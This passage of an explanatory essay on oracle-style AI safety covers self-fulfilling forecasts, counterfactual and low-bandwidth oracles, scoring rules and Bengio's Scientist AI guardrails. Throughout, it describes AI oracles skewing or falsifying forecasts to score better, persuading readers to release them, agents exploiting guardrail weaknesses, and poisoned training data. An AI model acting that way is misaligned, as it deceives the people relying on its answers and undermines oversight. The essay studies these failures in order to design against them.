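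Karnofsky had heard a version of this argument in which rival developers build agents to gain power quickly. He replied that a developer that careless about the danger would probably not use a theory of safe goals either. He thought the right response was to stop people from launching unsafe agents, which is a security problem.

The history of language models supports part of each side's case. Models could answer questions on almost any subject before they could carry out long tasks, so wide knowledge did not require much agency. But developers then gave their models web browsers and the ability to run code, the change that Levine describes in chatbots. An oracle's design cannot prevent this, because it depends on what people do with the oracle afterwards.

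Leaving every action to people doesn't always keep them in control either. Another commenter pointed out that most of the benefit of a very capable system would come from large, complicated plans that people follow without really understanding why. People would approve each step, but that gives them little control if nobody can tell what the steps would do together. Much then depends on whether anything in the oracle's training favours some outcomes over others.

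### The bank run

Developers usually train a forecaster with a scoring rule, which gives it a score based on its forecast and on what then happens. One common rule uses the squared error. If the forecast is p and the event has a true probability q, the expected squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero when the forecast is accurate. The second measures how uncertain the event is and is largest when q is one half. If the forecaster cannot change q, it can only reduce the first term, so it gets the best expected score by reporting its true estimate. Statisticians call such a scoring rule proper.

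Suppose an oracle publishes the probability of a bank run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. If the forecast is at least 0.5, it frightens depositors, and they run with probability 0.95. If it is lower, or if there is no forecast, they run with probability 0.3.

| Published forecast | Probability of a run after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
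| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

Both forecasts are accurate once published. But the second makes a run almost certain, which is easier to predict than a run that may or may not happen, so its expected error is less than a quarter of the first's. An oracle that maximises its score will therefore publish the second forecast. Over 1,000 such banks, its record would look excellent even though it would cause about 650 runs that the first forecast would have avoided.

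The scoring rule has no term for the bank's survival, and nobody gave the oracle a goal concerning banks. It still selects an answer because of what will happen after people read it, which an honest oracle must not do. Checking its accuracy would not reveal the problem, because about 95% of the bank runs it forecast at 0.95 would occur.

In 2012, a commenter on Karnofsky's post warned that an oracle able to model the effect of its own predictions might issue powerfully self-fulfilling prophecies without regard to what people value. It might also steer people toward asking it easier questions. Another commenter replied that this wouldn't happen if the oracle's reward depended only on the current question. That would remove the incentive to obtain easier questions later, but the oracle would still predict a bank run that its own prediction would cause.

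A performative prediction changes the probability of what it predicts. Several proposals are meant to remove the reward for choosing among such predictions, but each has a drawback.

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a counterfactual oracle, which earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. They deliberately assumed a worst case in which the oracle is extremely capable, it gets the highest possible reward for escaping human control, and at least one message exists that would let it escape.

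Each time the oracle answers, a random event decides whether to hide the answer. Suppose that this happens 1% of the time. An automatic system then waits to see what happens in the world and scores the hidden answer. In the other 99% of cases, the oracle receives zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. Its reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise.

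In the bank example, only the hidden cases affect the reward, and there the depositors see no forecast and run with probability 0.3. The answer 0.3 has an expected squared error of 0.21. The answer 0.95 now has an expected squared error of (0.95 − 0.3)² + 0.21, or about 0.63, because a forecast the depositors don't see cannot cause a run. The oracle therefore answers 0.3. Writing a message that would persuade a reader to release the oracle also does not increase the reward, since nobody reads the messages that affect it.

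This works only if people keep to strict conditions. If the answer stays hidden and the bank's managers put the same question to a second oracle, the first oracle will have an incentive to predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. The automatic scorer must also resist manipulation and be able to determine the correct answer. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, for example, people would have to test the treatment whenever the oracle's answer stayed hidden.

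Making an oracle counterfactual removes an incentive for it to influence people, but doesn't give developers a new way to check its answers about latent variables, such as whether the diamond is really in the SmartVault.

It also predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which is slightly different from what most people want to know. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this in a small experiment with 26 fictional companies. A simple neural network learned to predict each company's profit only from cases where people could not read its forecast. When people could read the forecast, the actual profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast.

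For a company that would have earned 6 without any forecast, the trained network predicts 6. Once people have read this forecast, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The only forecast that would come true after publication is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero in the hidden cases but not in the published ones.

This is often what people want from a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks hope the predictions will prove false because someone acted on them. If a counterfactual oracle gives a 40% chance that a dam will fail, engineers can repair the dam, and the forecast will have been useful even though it no longer holds.

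However, if the random event hides the warning about the dam, nobody repairs the dam. Hiding answers less often reduces this risk but slows learning, because the oracle learns only from hidden cases. If 1% of answers are hidden, it needs about 100 questions for each scored example. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in an imagined world that the system uses for planning. People then never lose a real answer, but they have to trust the system's model of a world in which nobody reads its answers.

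### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that people have judged safe. In the extreme case, it can answer only "yes" or "no". A single word is very unlikely to persuade anyone to release a dangerous system, whatever the system's aims.

Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this one earns its reward after people have read the answer, so it can still gain by influencing events. Suppose the bank oracle may say only "run" or "no run" and scores a point for being right. If it would be right 95% of the time after saying "run" and 70% of the time after saying "no run", it will announce a run, just as the unrestricted oracle did.

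Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise people to ask such an oracle only "top answer preserving" questions, whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks. The bank question fails this test because the best answer is "no run" if the oracle stays silent and "run" once it speaks. A question about whether it will rain tomorrow passes. To apply the test, people need to know roughly how others will react to the answer, and they may not know this for the questions that matter most.

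Short answers also carry little information. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 possible answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If they cannot check the first half before they receive the second, the two oracles could each supply part of a dangerous message. Each half would be one of the 32 trusted messages, but nobody would have checked all 1,024 combinations.

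Some useful questions, such as which research project to fund, have no obviously correct answer even in hindsight. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen project, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did. They allow people to judge this subjectively, which makes the design more widely useful but also rewards the oracle for choosing projects that will impress the judges. The predictable mistakes that Friedl and colleagues describe would then affect the reward.

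### What scoring rules can achieve

Hiding answers and shortening them both make an oracle less useful, so it would be better to find a scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts even when everyone reads them. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) asked whether one exists. They write f(p) for the probability the forecaster assigns to an event given that it has published the forecast p. A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, so it remains accurate after publication. In the invented bank run, 0.3 and 0.95 are fixed points.

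They found that the best-scoring forecast is usually not a fixed point at all. The bank oracle at least gives an accurate answer, but only because its depositors react in a single jump. Suppose that depositors at another bank react gradually, so that

f(p) = 0.24 + 0.2p

Every ten percentage points on the forecast add two points to the risk of a run. The only fixed point is 0.3, since 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.3. The expected squared error for a forecast p works out as

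0.6p² − 0.28p + 0.24

This is 0.21 at the fixed point, but it reaches its minimum of about 0.207 when p is about 0.233. The oracle will therefore announce a risk of 23%, although it estimates that the real risk after the announcement will be nearly 29%. A lower forecast makes a run less likely and therefore easier to predict, which outweighs the small inaccuracy.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such a case exists for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which any inaccurate forecast lowers the expected score when forecasts don't influence the outcome. Under fairly mild assumptions about how influence varies from case to case, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0.

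They also limit how large the inaccuracy can be. For two outcomes and the squared error, it is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from one half. In the example this limit is 0.2 × 0.267, or about 0.053, which is exactly the actual gap. An ordinary scoring rule will therefore lead to nearly honest answers if published forecasts hardly affect the event, as with the weather and the orbits of planets, but not financial markets.

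For questions with two outcomes, developers can make the forecast's inaccuracy as small as they like with a suitable scoring rule, as long as they know a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with this guarantee must penalize errors exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and only a few cents near one half. An AI trained this way might forecast badly wherever the penalties for errors were small.

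Such a rule still doesn't make the oracle indifferent between fixed points. The rule gives the best score to either the highest or the lowest accurate forecast, depending on how developers set it up. If they chose the version that rewards low forecasts, 0.3 would score better than 0.95 in the bank run. But that version would also reward a low forecast of a vaccine's uptake, where a high forecast that came true would be better for everyone.

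With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the possible error arbitrarily small, and this error grows at least in proportion to the influence when that influence is small. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using the squared error and randomly generated patterns of influence. In the 948 cases they could solve, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. That is roughly the error a forecaster would make by moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The patterns were random, so we can't infer from them how large the errors would be in real markets or elections.

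### Learning without credit for influence

These results concern a forecaster that takes its own influence into account when it maximises its score. Oesterheld and colleagues also consider training in which it gets no credit for that influence. The trainers observe what happens after one forecast, treat the result as fixed, and adjust the next forecast to fit it. In the simplest version, each new forecast equals the probability that the last one produced:

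pₜ₊₁ = f(pₜ)

For the bank whose depositors react gradually, a first forecast of 0 leads to 0.24, then 0.288, then 0.2976, and the forecasts approach the accurate answer of 0.3. Prediction markets can work in a similar way. If each trader is too small to move the price much, none of them gains by steering the event, and the market's forecast ends up close to a fixed point.

In the original bank run, this procedure settles at 0.3 if the first forecast is below 0.5 and at 0.95 otherwise. Honest training removes the oracle's incentive to influence the outcome, so the procedure doesn't favor the run for being easier to predict. This is an improvement, but an unlucky first forecast could still ruin the bank.

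Bengio and colleagues rely on a related idea, consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of published answers never feed back into the rewards. In their design, separate code around the predictor chooses between self-fulfilling forecasts, using explicit criteria that people can audit. In the bank example, the code could have a rule to publish whichever accurate forecast makes a run less likely.

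This makes the decision visible. However, the complete system then selects some answers for their effects, even if the predictor inside it does not. Whoever writes the criteria will have some power over markets and elections, and on many questions people will disagree about which self-fulfilling forecast is better.

An oracle could avoid choosing by reporting all the possibilities. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes one that reports a set of self-consistent answers. The paper, written with the help of an AI assistant, offers a proof that such a set always exists, is never empty, and shrinks to the usual single estimate when publication makes no difference. In the bank example, the oracle might report that both 0.3 and 0.95 could come true. Readers would then know that the result depended on their own reaction, which they could not learn from either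 number alone. But this answer is less helpful to people deciding whether to withdraw their savings, and some may withdraw them to be safe.

### Forecasting actions that nobody takes

People often want to know what would happen if they did something, which gives an oracle another opportunity to influence events. Suppose a regulator can guarantee a bank's deposits or do nothing. The true probability of a run is 0.3 with the guarantee and 0.95 without it. The regulator asks an oracle for both numbers, then takes the action with the lower reported risk.

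An honest oracle reports that the probability of a run is 0.3 with a deposit guarantee and 0.95 without one. The regulator guarantees the deposits, and the oracle's expected squared error is 0.21. If the oracle instead claims that the guarantee would raise the probability to 0.99, the regulator does nothing, a run probably follows, and the expected error is only 0.0475. The false claim doesn't add to the oracle's error because nobody finds out what the guarantee would have done.

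*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies scores that depend on the forecast, the action and the outcome, for forecasts that can influence the events they predict. Most earlier work on scoring rules assumed that forecasts had no such influence. John McCarthy made the assumption explicit in 1956, stating that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event.

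One remedy is for the regulator to occasionally choose at random among all the actions. A false claim about the guarantee could then lower the oracle's score. But the regulator would sometimes have to leave a bank unprotected on purpose. Making this very rare would require far more training data, because the oracle's claims about the worse action would rarely be tested.

The regulator could also let the oracle choose the action and then reward the oracle in proportion to how well things turn out. This gives the oracle a reason to choose well, but it also turns the oracle into an agent whose goal is whatever the regulator measures.

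*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making several predictors compete for rewards that always add to zero. Suppose two oracles advise the regulator, and each earns the other's error minus its own. If both make the false claim about the guarantee, the run becomes easier for both to predict, so neither gains an advantage. If one tells the truth and the regulator acts on the more hopeful forecast, the regulator guarantees the deposits. The honest oracle then has an expected error of 0.21, while the other's is (0.99 − 0.3)² + 0.21, or about 0.69, so an oracle earns more by telling the truth whenever the other lies.

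The reward for making events predictable disappears because both oracles would share it equally. But the experimental support so far comes only from a toy environment. The example also assumes that both oracles know the true probabilities. If both had learned the same mistake about deposit guarantees, competition would not expose it.

### Conditioning a predictive model

Developers can also train a model to predict text or other observations, without scoring any answers to people's questions. They then have it predict what would be observed under some condition. For example, someone who wants a cure for a disease could give the model the title page of a paper announcing one and have it predict the rest. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) examines how people might use such models to reduce the dangers of advanced AI.

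The main difficulty is that a good predictor has to account for who would have written the text. If a powerful AI with harmful aims might already exist, it could be the most likely author of a brilliant paper. The model would then predict what that AI would write, including anything meant to mislead readers.

To illustrate how the request affects this risk, suppose the model assigns a 1% probability to such an AI existing and, if it exists, it has a 50% chance of producing whichever text the user requests. If it doesn't exist, people may write the text themselves.

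| Requested text | Chance that people write it if no such AI exists | Probability that the AI is the author |
|---|---|---|
| A competent paper | 50% | 1% |
| An outstanding paper | 10% | 5% |
| A breakthrough far beyond current science | 0.1% | 83% |

In every row, the model starts with a 1% probability that the AI exists. The probability rises because people rarely write the more impressive texts, so seeing one is evidence that something else wrote it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues more generally that asking for more impressive output means conditioning on something less likely, which increases the risk of predicting a harmful AI's output.

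The user could ask for a paper from 2010, when no harmful AI existed. But the model has to treat the date as real, and a harmful AI could put a false date on its own paper. Even if the model would otherwise accept the date, a breakthrough by scientists in 2010 may be so unlikely that forgery is the better explanation.

According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, the method is most useful while the model assigns a low probability to a superintelligent, harmful AI already existing. If that probability is well below one half, conditioning on a good outcome can do much better than hoping for one. The advantage shrinks as the model receives evidence of more capable AI systems, which is also when people would most like to use the method.

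The predictor may correctly identify the most probable text, but anyone who follows the instructions in that text will carry out a plan that a harmful AI would have written. This danger exists even if the predictor has no goals of its own and isn't rewarded for influencing readers.

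## The case for a predictor built without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a system that can predict what somebody would write and, separately, judge whether it is true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed this system, the Scientist AI, as a possible alternative to the general-purpose agents that companies are building. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal, is now developing it.

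Bengio and colleagues think the main danger comes from goals that developers never specified. A model that imitates human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding it for pleasing people teaches it to choose outputs for their effects.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026), an overview from LawZero, compares LawZero's intended system to the laws of physics. Gravity pulls an apple down in the same way no matter who is sleeping under the tree. The overview divides agency into the actions available to a system, its preferences between outcomes, and its intelligence. A scale's only available action is to display weights, for instance, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. LawZero hopes to make the Scientist AI very intelligent while limiting its actions and giving it no preferences.

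### Facts and claims

The design begins with the training data. Epistemic contextualization rewrites this data so that established facts look different from claims that somebody made. Bengio and colleagues take an example from a flat-Earth website. The same sentence could appear in two forms:

- As a fact: "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²."
- As a claim: "In 2025, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²."

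Only the second version is true, and developers put that one in the training data. They use the factual form only for direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements. They record almost everything else, including the conclusions of scientific papers, as a claim with a source and a date.

Suppose someone fills the internet with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on these claims will tend to repeat them, and more so as their number grows. Fornasiere and colleagues expect a model trained on contextualized data to learn more about the people who make such claims, without necessarily treating the claims as true.

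People can then ask either what somebody would say or, in the factual form, whether the statement is true. Bengio (2025) explains in a November talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that the first question gets the kind of answer an ordinary language model gives.

### The Bayesian posterior

The developers train a predictor, Q, to estimate how probable each statement is given all the data. Its target is the Bayesian posterior:

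Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement, x is any context given with the question, and Dₙ is the set of n training records. P₀ is the prior, the probabilities before seeing any data. It covers a very wide range of causal explanations of the world and gives more weight to those with short descriptions.

An invented example shows how claims affect the posterior. Suppose the prior gives a 10% probability that a compound is toxic, and the data contain two records. In one, the manufacturer states that the compound is safe, which it would do 99% of the time if the compound were safe and 90% of the time if it were toxic. In the other, a laboratory reports that the compound is toxic, which it would do 80% of the time if the compound were toxic and 5% of the time if it were not.

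The manufacturer's statement hardly changes the odds, because the company would probably say the same thing whether or not the compound was toxic. The laboratory's report multiplies the odds of toxicity by 16. Together, the two records raise the probability that the compound is toxic from 10% to about 62%. The probability that the manufacturer's next statement will call the compound safe is about 93%. Both answers are honest and come from the same data.

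The posterior is non-strategic because it depends only on the prior and the data. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a large body of text, so the predictor has to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective, J, that is zero only when the predictor's answer to every question matches the posterior. This requirement matters because most interesting questions have no recorded answers to train on.

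### Questions about facts nobody has observed

In many statistical models, a variable gets its meaning from labelled examples, so asking about something without labels is hard. The Scientist AI instead identifies each variable by a sentence. Bengio hopes it will interpret new sentences as language models already do, by combining familiar words. If the data contain enough about diamonds, rooms and thefts, people could ask whether a particular diamond is in a particular room, even if no record gives the answer.

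One objection is that the data contain few verified facts outside mathematics and science, so the predictor might rarely see the factual form used for anything like a theft. Bengio and colleagues reply that every claim also gives the predictor practice with facts. When a record reports that someone asserted X, the predictor must consider "X is true" as one possible explanation and give it a probability. Training then adjusts that probability according to how well the explanation helps to account for the data.

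A second trained component, the explainer, generates candidate explanations. For example, if somebody asks whether a mathematical conjecture is true, it might generate a proof sketch. The predictor then evaluates each statement in the sketch. The system can repeat this with several sets of explanations and average the results.

Fornasiere and colleagues call this component the generator, and they accept that it will sometimes produce misleading arguments. They hope that a neutral predictor can judge those arguments correctly, much as a court can hear a biased witness and still reach a fair verdict. People can also inspect the explanations. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor might still contain beliefs that it cannot put into words.

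### Training without feedback from consequences

Consequence-invariant training prevents the effects of published answers from influencing which predictor the developers end up with. The developers train on a fixed set of records, and they can't reward a predictor because its answers led to good results or choose between saved versions by comparing the errors each made after release. Bengio also rules out rewards for effects that the system only anticipates, since it could otherwise learn to bias its answers in ways that make later questions easier.

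The predictor can still learn about consequences, such as how a forecast would affect a market, but training scores its estimates only by how well they fit the posterior. If developers later observe the actual effect, they can add it to the data for a new predictor.

Developers would have to be strict about not selecting a predictor for the consequences of its forecasts. A company that trained ten designs and kept the one whose forecasts earned the most money would be selecting for consequences, even if no individual training run did so.

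Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. If the prior treats future events as equivalent, such as heads and tails in a coin toss that has not yet happened, exchanging them must not change how training treats the corresponding predictors. A reward for making the coin land heads would break this rule, because it would favour a different predictor after the exchange.

In their example, a marker moves along a line one step at a time. The predictor publishes the probability of a step to the right, and publishing it makes it the true probability as long as it lies between 25% and 75%. Left and right are otherwise equivalent. If a predictor that satisfies the rule publishes 60% when the marker is at +3, it must publish 40% when the marker is at −3. It therefore can't steer the marker towards +5 from both places, since that would require publishing a probability above 50% each time.

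The predictor could still steer towards zero by pushing left from +3 and right from −3, because swapping left and right does not move zero. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave open exactly how the mathematical rule relates to the requirement that training must not reward consequences.

### The code around the predictor

Separate code, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, carries out any actions the system needs to take. Developers can read and audit this code. It can search databases, send the predictor a series of questions, and release or withhold an answer.

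Before releasing an answer, the code runs a safety check called the guardrail. It uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would increase the risk of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set limit. The guardrail measures risk in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the harm. Raising this probability from 0.1% to 1%, for example, increases the log-odds by about 2.3.

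The code also chooses between self-fulfilling forecasts like those in the bank run. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that it could pick the forecast that commits to the least about the future. They note that getting accurate answers about what each forecast would cause is still an open problem.

### The safety theorem

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from 2 July, presents the work of Bengio and colleagues as a formal safety case. Its central theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous in this sense if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an acceptable amount, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem states that

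probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, Bengio and colleagues take untrained predictors with random internal values and sort them into bands by loss, which is their score on J. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band.

If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. But if training could increase the share by a factor of 10¹², the bound would be 1, which is no protection.

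The proof takes only a few lines. The dangerous share of each band is at most C × R after training, so the dangerous share of all the bands together is too. The argument for safety therefore depends on its assumptions:

- Harm requires many coordinated errors, or very large ones, so that dangerous predictors are rare within every band.
- Training does not greatly increase their share. Bengio and colleagues argue for this from consequence-invariance, because nothing in training directly rewards causing the harm.
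- Nobody has chosen the prior or the data to bring about a harmful result.
- A system that used the exact posterior behind the same guardrail would be safe enough.

The theorem does not cover misuse, ordinary mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or several predictors interacting.

C and R are also very hard to measure. Finding many dangerous predictors within a narrow band would show that R was large. But if we found none in a million, we still couldn't tell whether R was 10⁻¹² or 10⁻⁷. The bands that matter most are especially hard to sample, because a network with random internal values almost never predicts well. For those bands, R measures how many of the good predictors are dangerous, and we can't learn that from networks that produce nonsense.

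### How rare are dangerous predictors?

In his talk, Bengio illustrates the rarity argument with the board game Go. He supposes that only about one move in 100 is good enough against a reasonable opponent, and that a player has to make about 100 moves. The chance of choosing a good move every time at random is

0.01¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰

This is about as likely as correctly guessing 664 coin tosses in a row. Bengio uses the number of bits, here 664, as a measure of agency. A system that reliably gets people to give it more power would also have to make many suitable choices, so he expects such systems to make up an extremely small fraction of possible predictors.

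Bengio and colleagues apply the same idea to a guardrail that checks the replies of a chatbot for people with mental health problems. To do serious damage to 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each. If 1% of predictors would make any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only to convey the scale, and their theorem does not assume independence.

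Real errors often have a common cause. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 judges replies by how kind they would sound to an ordinary reader. If all 10,000 harmful replies sound kind, this predictor will approve them all. The share of dangerous predictors is then at least one in 1,000, however many harmful replies there are.

Good predictors are extremely rare among random networks too. The chance of guessing the answers to all 100 questions, each with 100 possible answers, is also 10⁻²⁰⁰. Training finds them because it rewards each correct answer. The risk therefore depends on whether anything in training favours the dangerous pattern. Consequence-invariance is a good reason to think nothing does if the pattern comes from a plan to influence the world, but a much weaker one if it comes from a simple habit that also helps the predictor fit its data.

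### Trusting only confident answers

Bengio claimed in the same talk that this approach could be safe without solving ELK. He imagines using the predictor to label a statement "true" if its probability is close to 1, "false" if it is close to 0, and "unknown" if it is anywhere in between.

The predictor would learn from statements whose truth the developers are sure of. Bengio expects that, with enough data and computation, its confident answers of "true" or "false" would be reliable. At worst, it would answer "unknown" when it had learned the answer, and that reply would be uninformative. For example, it might give confident answers only to questions that people could in principle have answered themselves.

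This would fall short of what ELK requires, because the predictor's answers might leave out useful knowledge it has. It could still be enough for many safety decisions, since people can refuse to act unless they get a confident answer.

Future harm is rarely certain, so Bengio replaces "this action will cause harm" with a statement about probability, such as "the posterior probability of harm is below 1%." The second statement is either true or false even if the first has no definite answer yet, and with enough computation the predictor could in principle determine whether it is true.

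Bengio and colleagues later made the claim more precise. They count an answer as overconfident if, for instance, the predictor gives a statement more than 95% probability when the posterior gives it less than 90%. They prove that such answers become vanishingly rare as training continues. But the proof assumes that the predictor's answers approach the posterior on nearly all the questions people will ask, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption.

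"Nearly all" may not be enough if something is searching for exceptions. Suppose the predictor is overconfident about one plan in a million, and an AI agent submits 10 million plans for approval. About ten will get through by mistake even if the agent chooses plans at random, and an agent that looks for the predictor's weaknesses could get more through. Bengio said in the talk that developers would also have to design the agents so that they don't exploit the guardrail this way.

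### What "unknown" costs

In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, and a guardrail permits each one only if the predictor confidently answers "true" to the statement "the probability of harm is below 1%".

| Posterior probability of harm | Actions | "True" | "False" | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 950 | 700 | 0 | 250 |
| 1% or more | 50 | 0 | 30 | 20 |

The guardrail permits 700 actions and blocks 300, including all 50 risky ones and 250 that would have been acceptable. If the developers let the "unknown" actions through, they would permit those 250 but also 20 of the risky ones.

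A predictor that always answered "unknown" would never be overconfident, but it would be useless. The harder problem is that "unknown" will probably be most common for new and complicated plans, which are the ones people most want help with.

Withholding an answer is not always safe. If a doctor asks about a treatment for a dying patient, withholding the answer may be the worst choice. For their guardrail, Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and they say that cases where it isn't need a separate analysis.

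Even the permitted actions could add up to a serious risk. If each of the 700 had a probability of harm just under 1%, and the risks were independent, at least one would almost certainly cause harm. To keep the total risk to about 1%, the developers would have to limit the risk of each action to about 0.0014%. Such a small probability is harder to estimate confidently, so the predictor would answer "unknown" more often. Bengio and colleagues recognise that individually acceptable risks can combine, and they suggest giving the system a total risk budget.

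### Whether a human simulator could survive

The one-sided guarantee would fail if the predictor gave confident but false answers, as a human simulator does. The simulator's errors are consistent with each other without any plan to coordinate them, because it always makes the mistakes people would make.

Contextualization removes one reason for training to produce such a simulator. When people mislabel scenes in the SmartVault, training penalizes a direct translator for answering correctly. Contextualized data records only that a guard stated the diamond was there, so an honest predictor can correctly predict the guard's mistaken statement and still answer, without penalty, that the diamond is gone.

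But the predictor might still take "the diamond is in the room" to mean "careful people would conclude that the diamond is in the room". To predict the data well, it has to represent both the diamond and what people believe about it. It then has to learn from the data which of the two a factual question is about.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the ordinary meaning is the better explanation. People's statements about a diamond usually depend on where the diamond is. Its location also explains measurements, insurance claims and other people's statements in many languages. If the predictor gave the sentence a different meaning, its answers should conflict with some of this evidence.

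This argument is strong against a crude simulator. The records contain many cases where everyone was wrong and somebody later proved it, so "true" can't mean "what people believed at the time". The argument is weaker against a simulator of people who have investigated carefully. Such people rarely contradict themselves, and they usually agree with the measurements. They are wrong mainly when no investigation would reveal the mistake, so training has no verified record of those cases to use. Better labels for the SmartVault fall short for the same reason.

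The predictor might also be unsure which meaning is right, and this would make it cautious. Suppose the diamond is gone but looks safe, so the sentence has a 2% probability under the ordinary meaning and 98% under the other. If the predictor gives the ordinary meaning a weight of 70%, its combined answer is about 31%, which counts as "unknown", and a guardrail would block the plan. But if that weight is only 1%, the combined answer is about 97%, and the predictor confidently reports that the diamond is there.

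The rarity argument doesn't show which weights training will produce. Bengio and colleagues reply that a harmful shift in meaning would have to be rare, since it would conflict with paraphrases and with logical relations between sentences. But a predictor that imitated careful people could avoid most of those conflicts.

If the posterior itself favours the wrong meaning, a predictor that matches it would be a human simulator with a perfect score. This predictor might not even count as dangerous under the theorem, which uses the same posterior to calculate the probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem does not establish whether the posterior accounts for the relevant dangers.

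### Whether the impossibility theorem applies

The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues also covers systems without goals, so removing the predictor's goals does not get around it, though the way the Scientist AI learns might. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both the theorem and the 2026 safety case.

The result about evaluators who make predictable mistakes assumes that training rewards a system for matching the evaluator's answer. Contextualization avoids this by recording that answer as a claim. The problem would return if the contextualization software made predictable mistakes. For example, if it always marked a certain company's test results as facts and some of them were false, the predictor would do best by learning which statements the software marks as facts rather than which are true.

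The main theorem applies even if every training record is correct, but it assumes that training does not favor one system over another when both do equally well on those records. The requirement on J contradicts that assumption, because a predictor can get the best score only by matching the posterior on every question, including those nobody can check. If developers could satisfy this requirement, and words had their ordinary meanings in the posterior, the theorem would not apply.

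However, the requirement describes what the training objective must achieve, but not how. Developers can compare the predictor's answers with recorded facts, but for everything else they have to rely on the prior and on whether the answers are consistent with each other. If a human simulator could do as well on these tests as an honest predictor, training would again not favor the honest predictor.

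So the theorem does not refute the Scientist AI, but it remains an obstacle to the safety case. The disagreement is about whether the structure of language and the preference for simple explanations are enough to determine what factual questions mean. This is partly an empirical question, and Bengio and colleagues describe their claims about meaning as assumptions that should be tested for any actual system.

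### Drifting meanings and poisoned data

After his talk, someone asked Bengio which part of the programme he expected to be hardest. He said the meanings of the unobserved variables might drift. He had reasons to think this wouldn't happen but couldn't rule it out, and he suggested comparing how the predictor and a normal language model use words.

This comparison would reveal a predictor that used "diamond" to mean "egg", but it might miss one that used "true" to mean "what people would conclude", because a normal language model also learns from what people write. A better test would use cases where the experimenters know the truth but nearly everyone else would get it wrong. Bengio and colleagues propose several other tests, such as asking the same question in different languages, or comparing answers about whether something is true with answers about whether people claim it.

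Another audience member worried that attackers could plant false statements in the training data. Bengio replied that these would enter as claims, labeled with their sources. An instruction on a web page to ignore earlier instructions would likewise be recorded as words on the page, so the system would have no reason to obey it.

This helps, but false claims can still influence the posterior. In the toxic compound example, a forger could invent a second laboratory report. If the predictor treated the two laboratories as independent and equally reliable, the probability of toxicity would rise from about 62% to 96%. The predictor has to detect fake sources and sources that have copied each other. Bengio and colleagues accept that attacks on the contextualization software, or on large parts of the data, are still possible.

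### Cost and competition

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that honesty requires changing only the training objective and how developers process the data. According to the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, Bengio thinks the new design need not cost more and could be more capable as well as more honest. Wiblin also reports that critics doubt the method would be so technically sound in practice or could arrive in time to matter, given how quickly other systems are improving and how much it costs to match them.

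Some drawbacks are obvious. Developers would have to contextualize an enormous amount of text, and they couldn't simply adapt an existing language model, because the predictor is supposed to start from random values. Using the explainer also takes extra computation. For example, a system that averaged over 20 sets of explanations would have to evaluate each set before answering.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the predictor should in principle be able to do everything an ordinary language model does, because contextualized text keeps the original words and adds information about them. They describe this as an engineering requirement that their paper does not test.

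### Agency in the surrounding code

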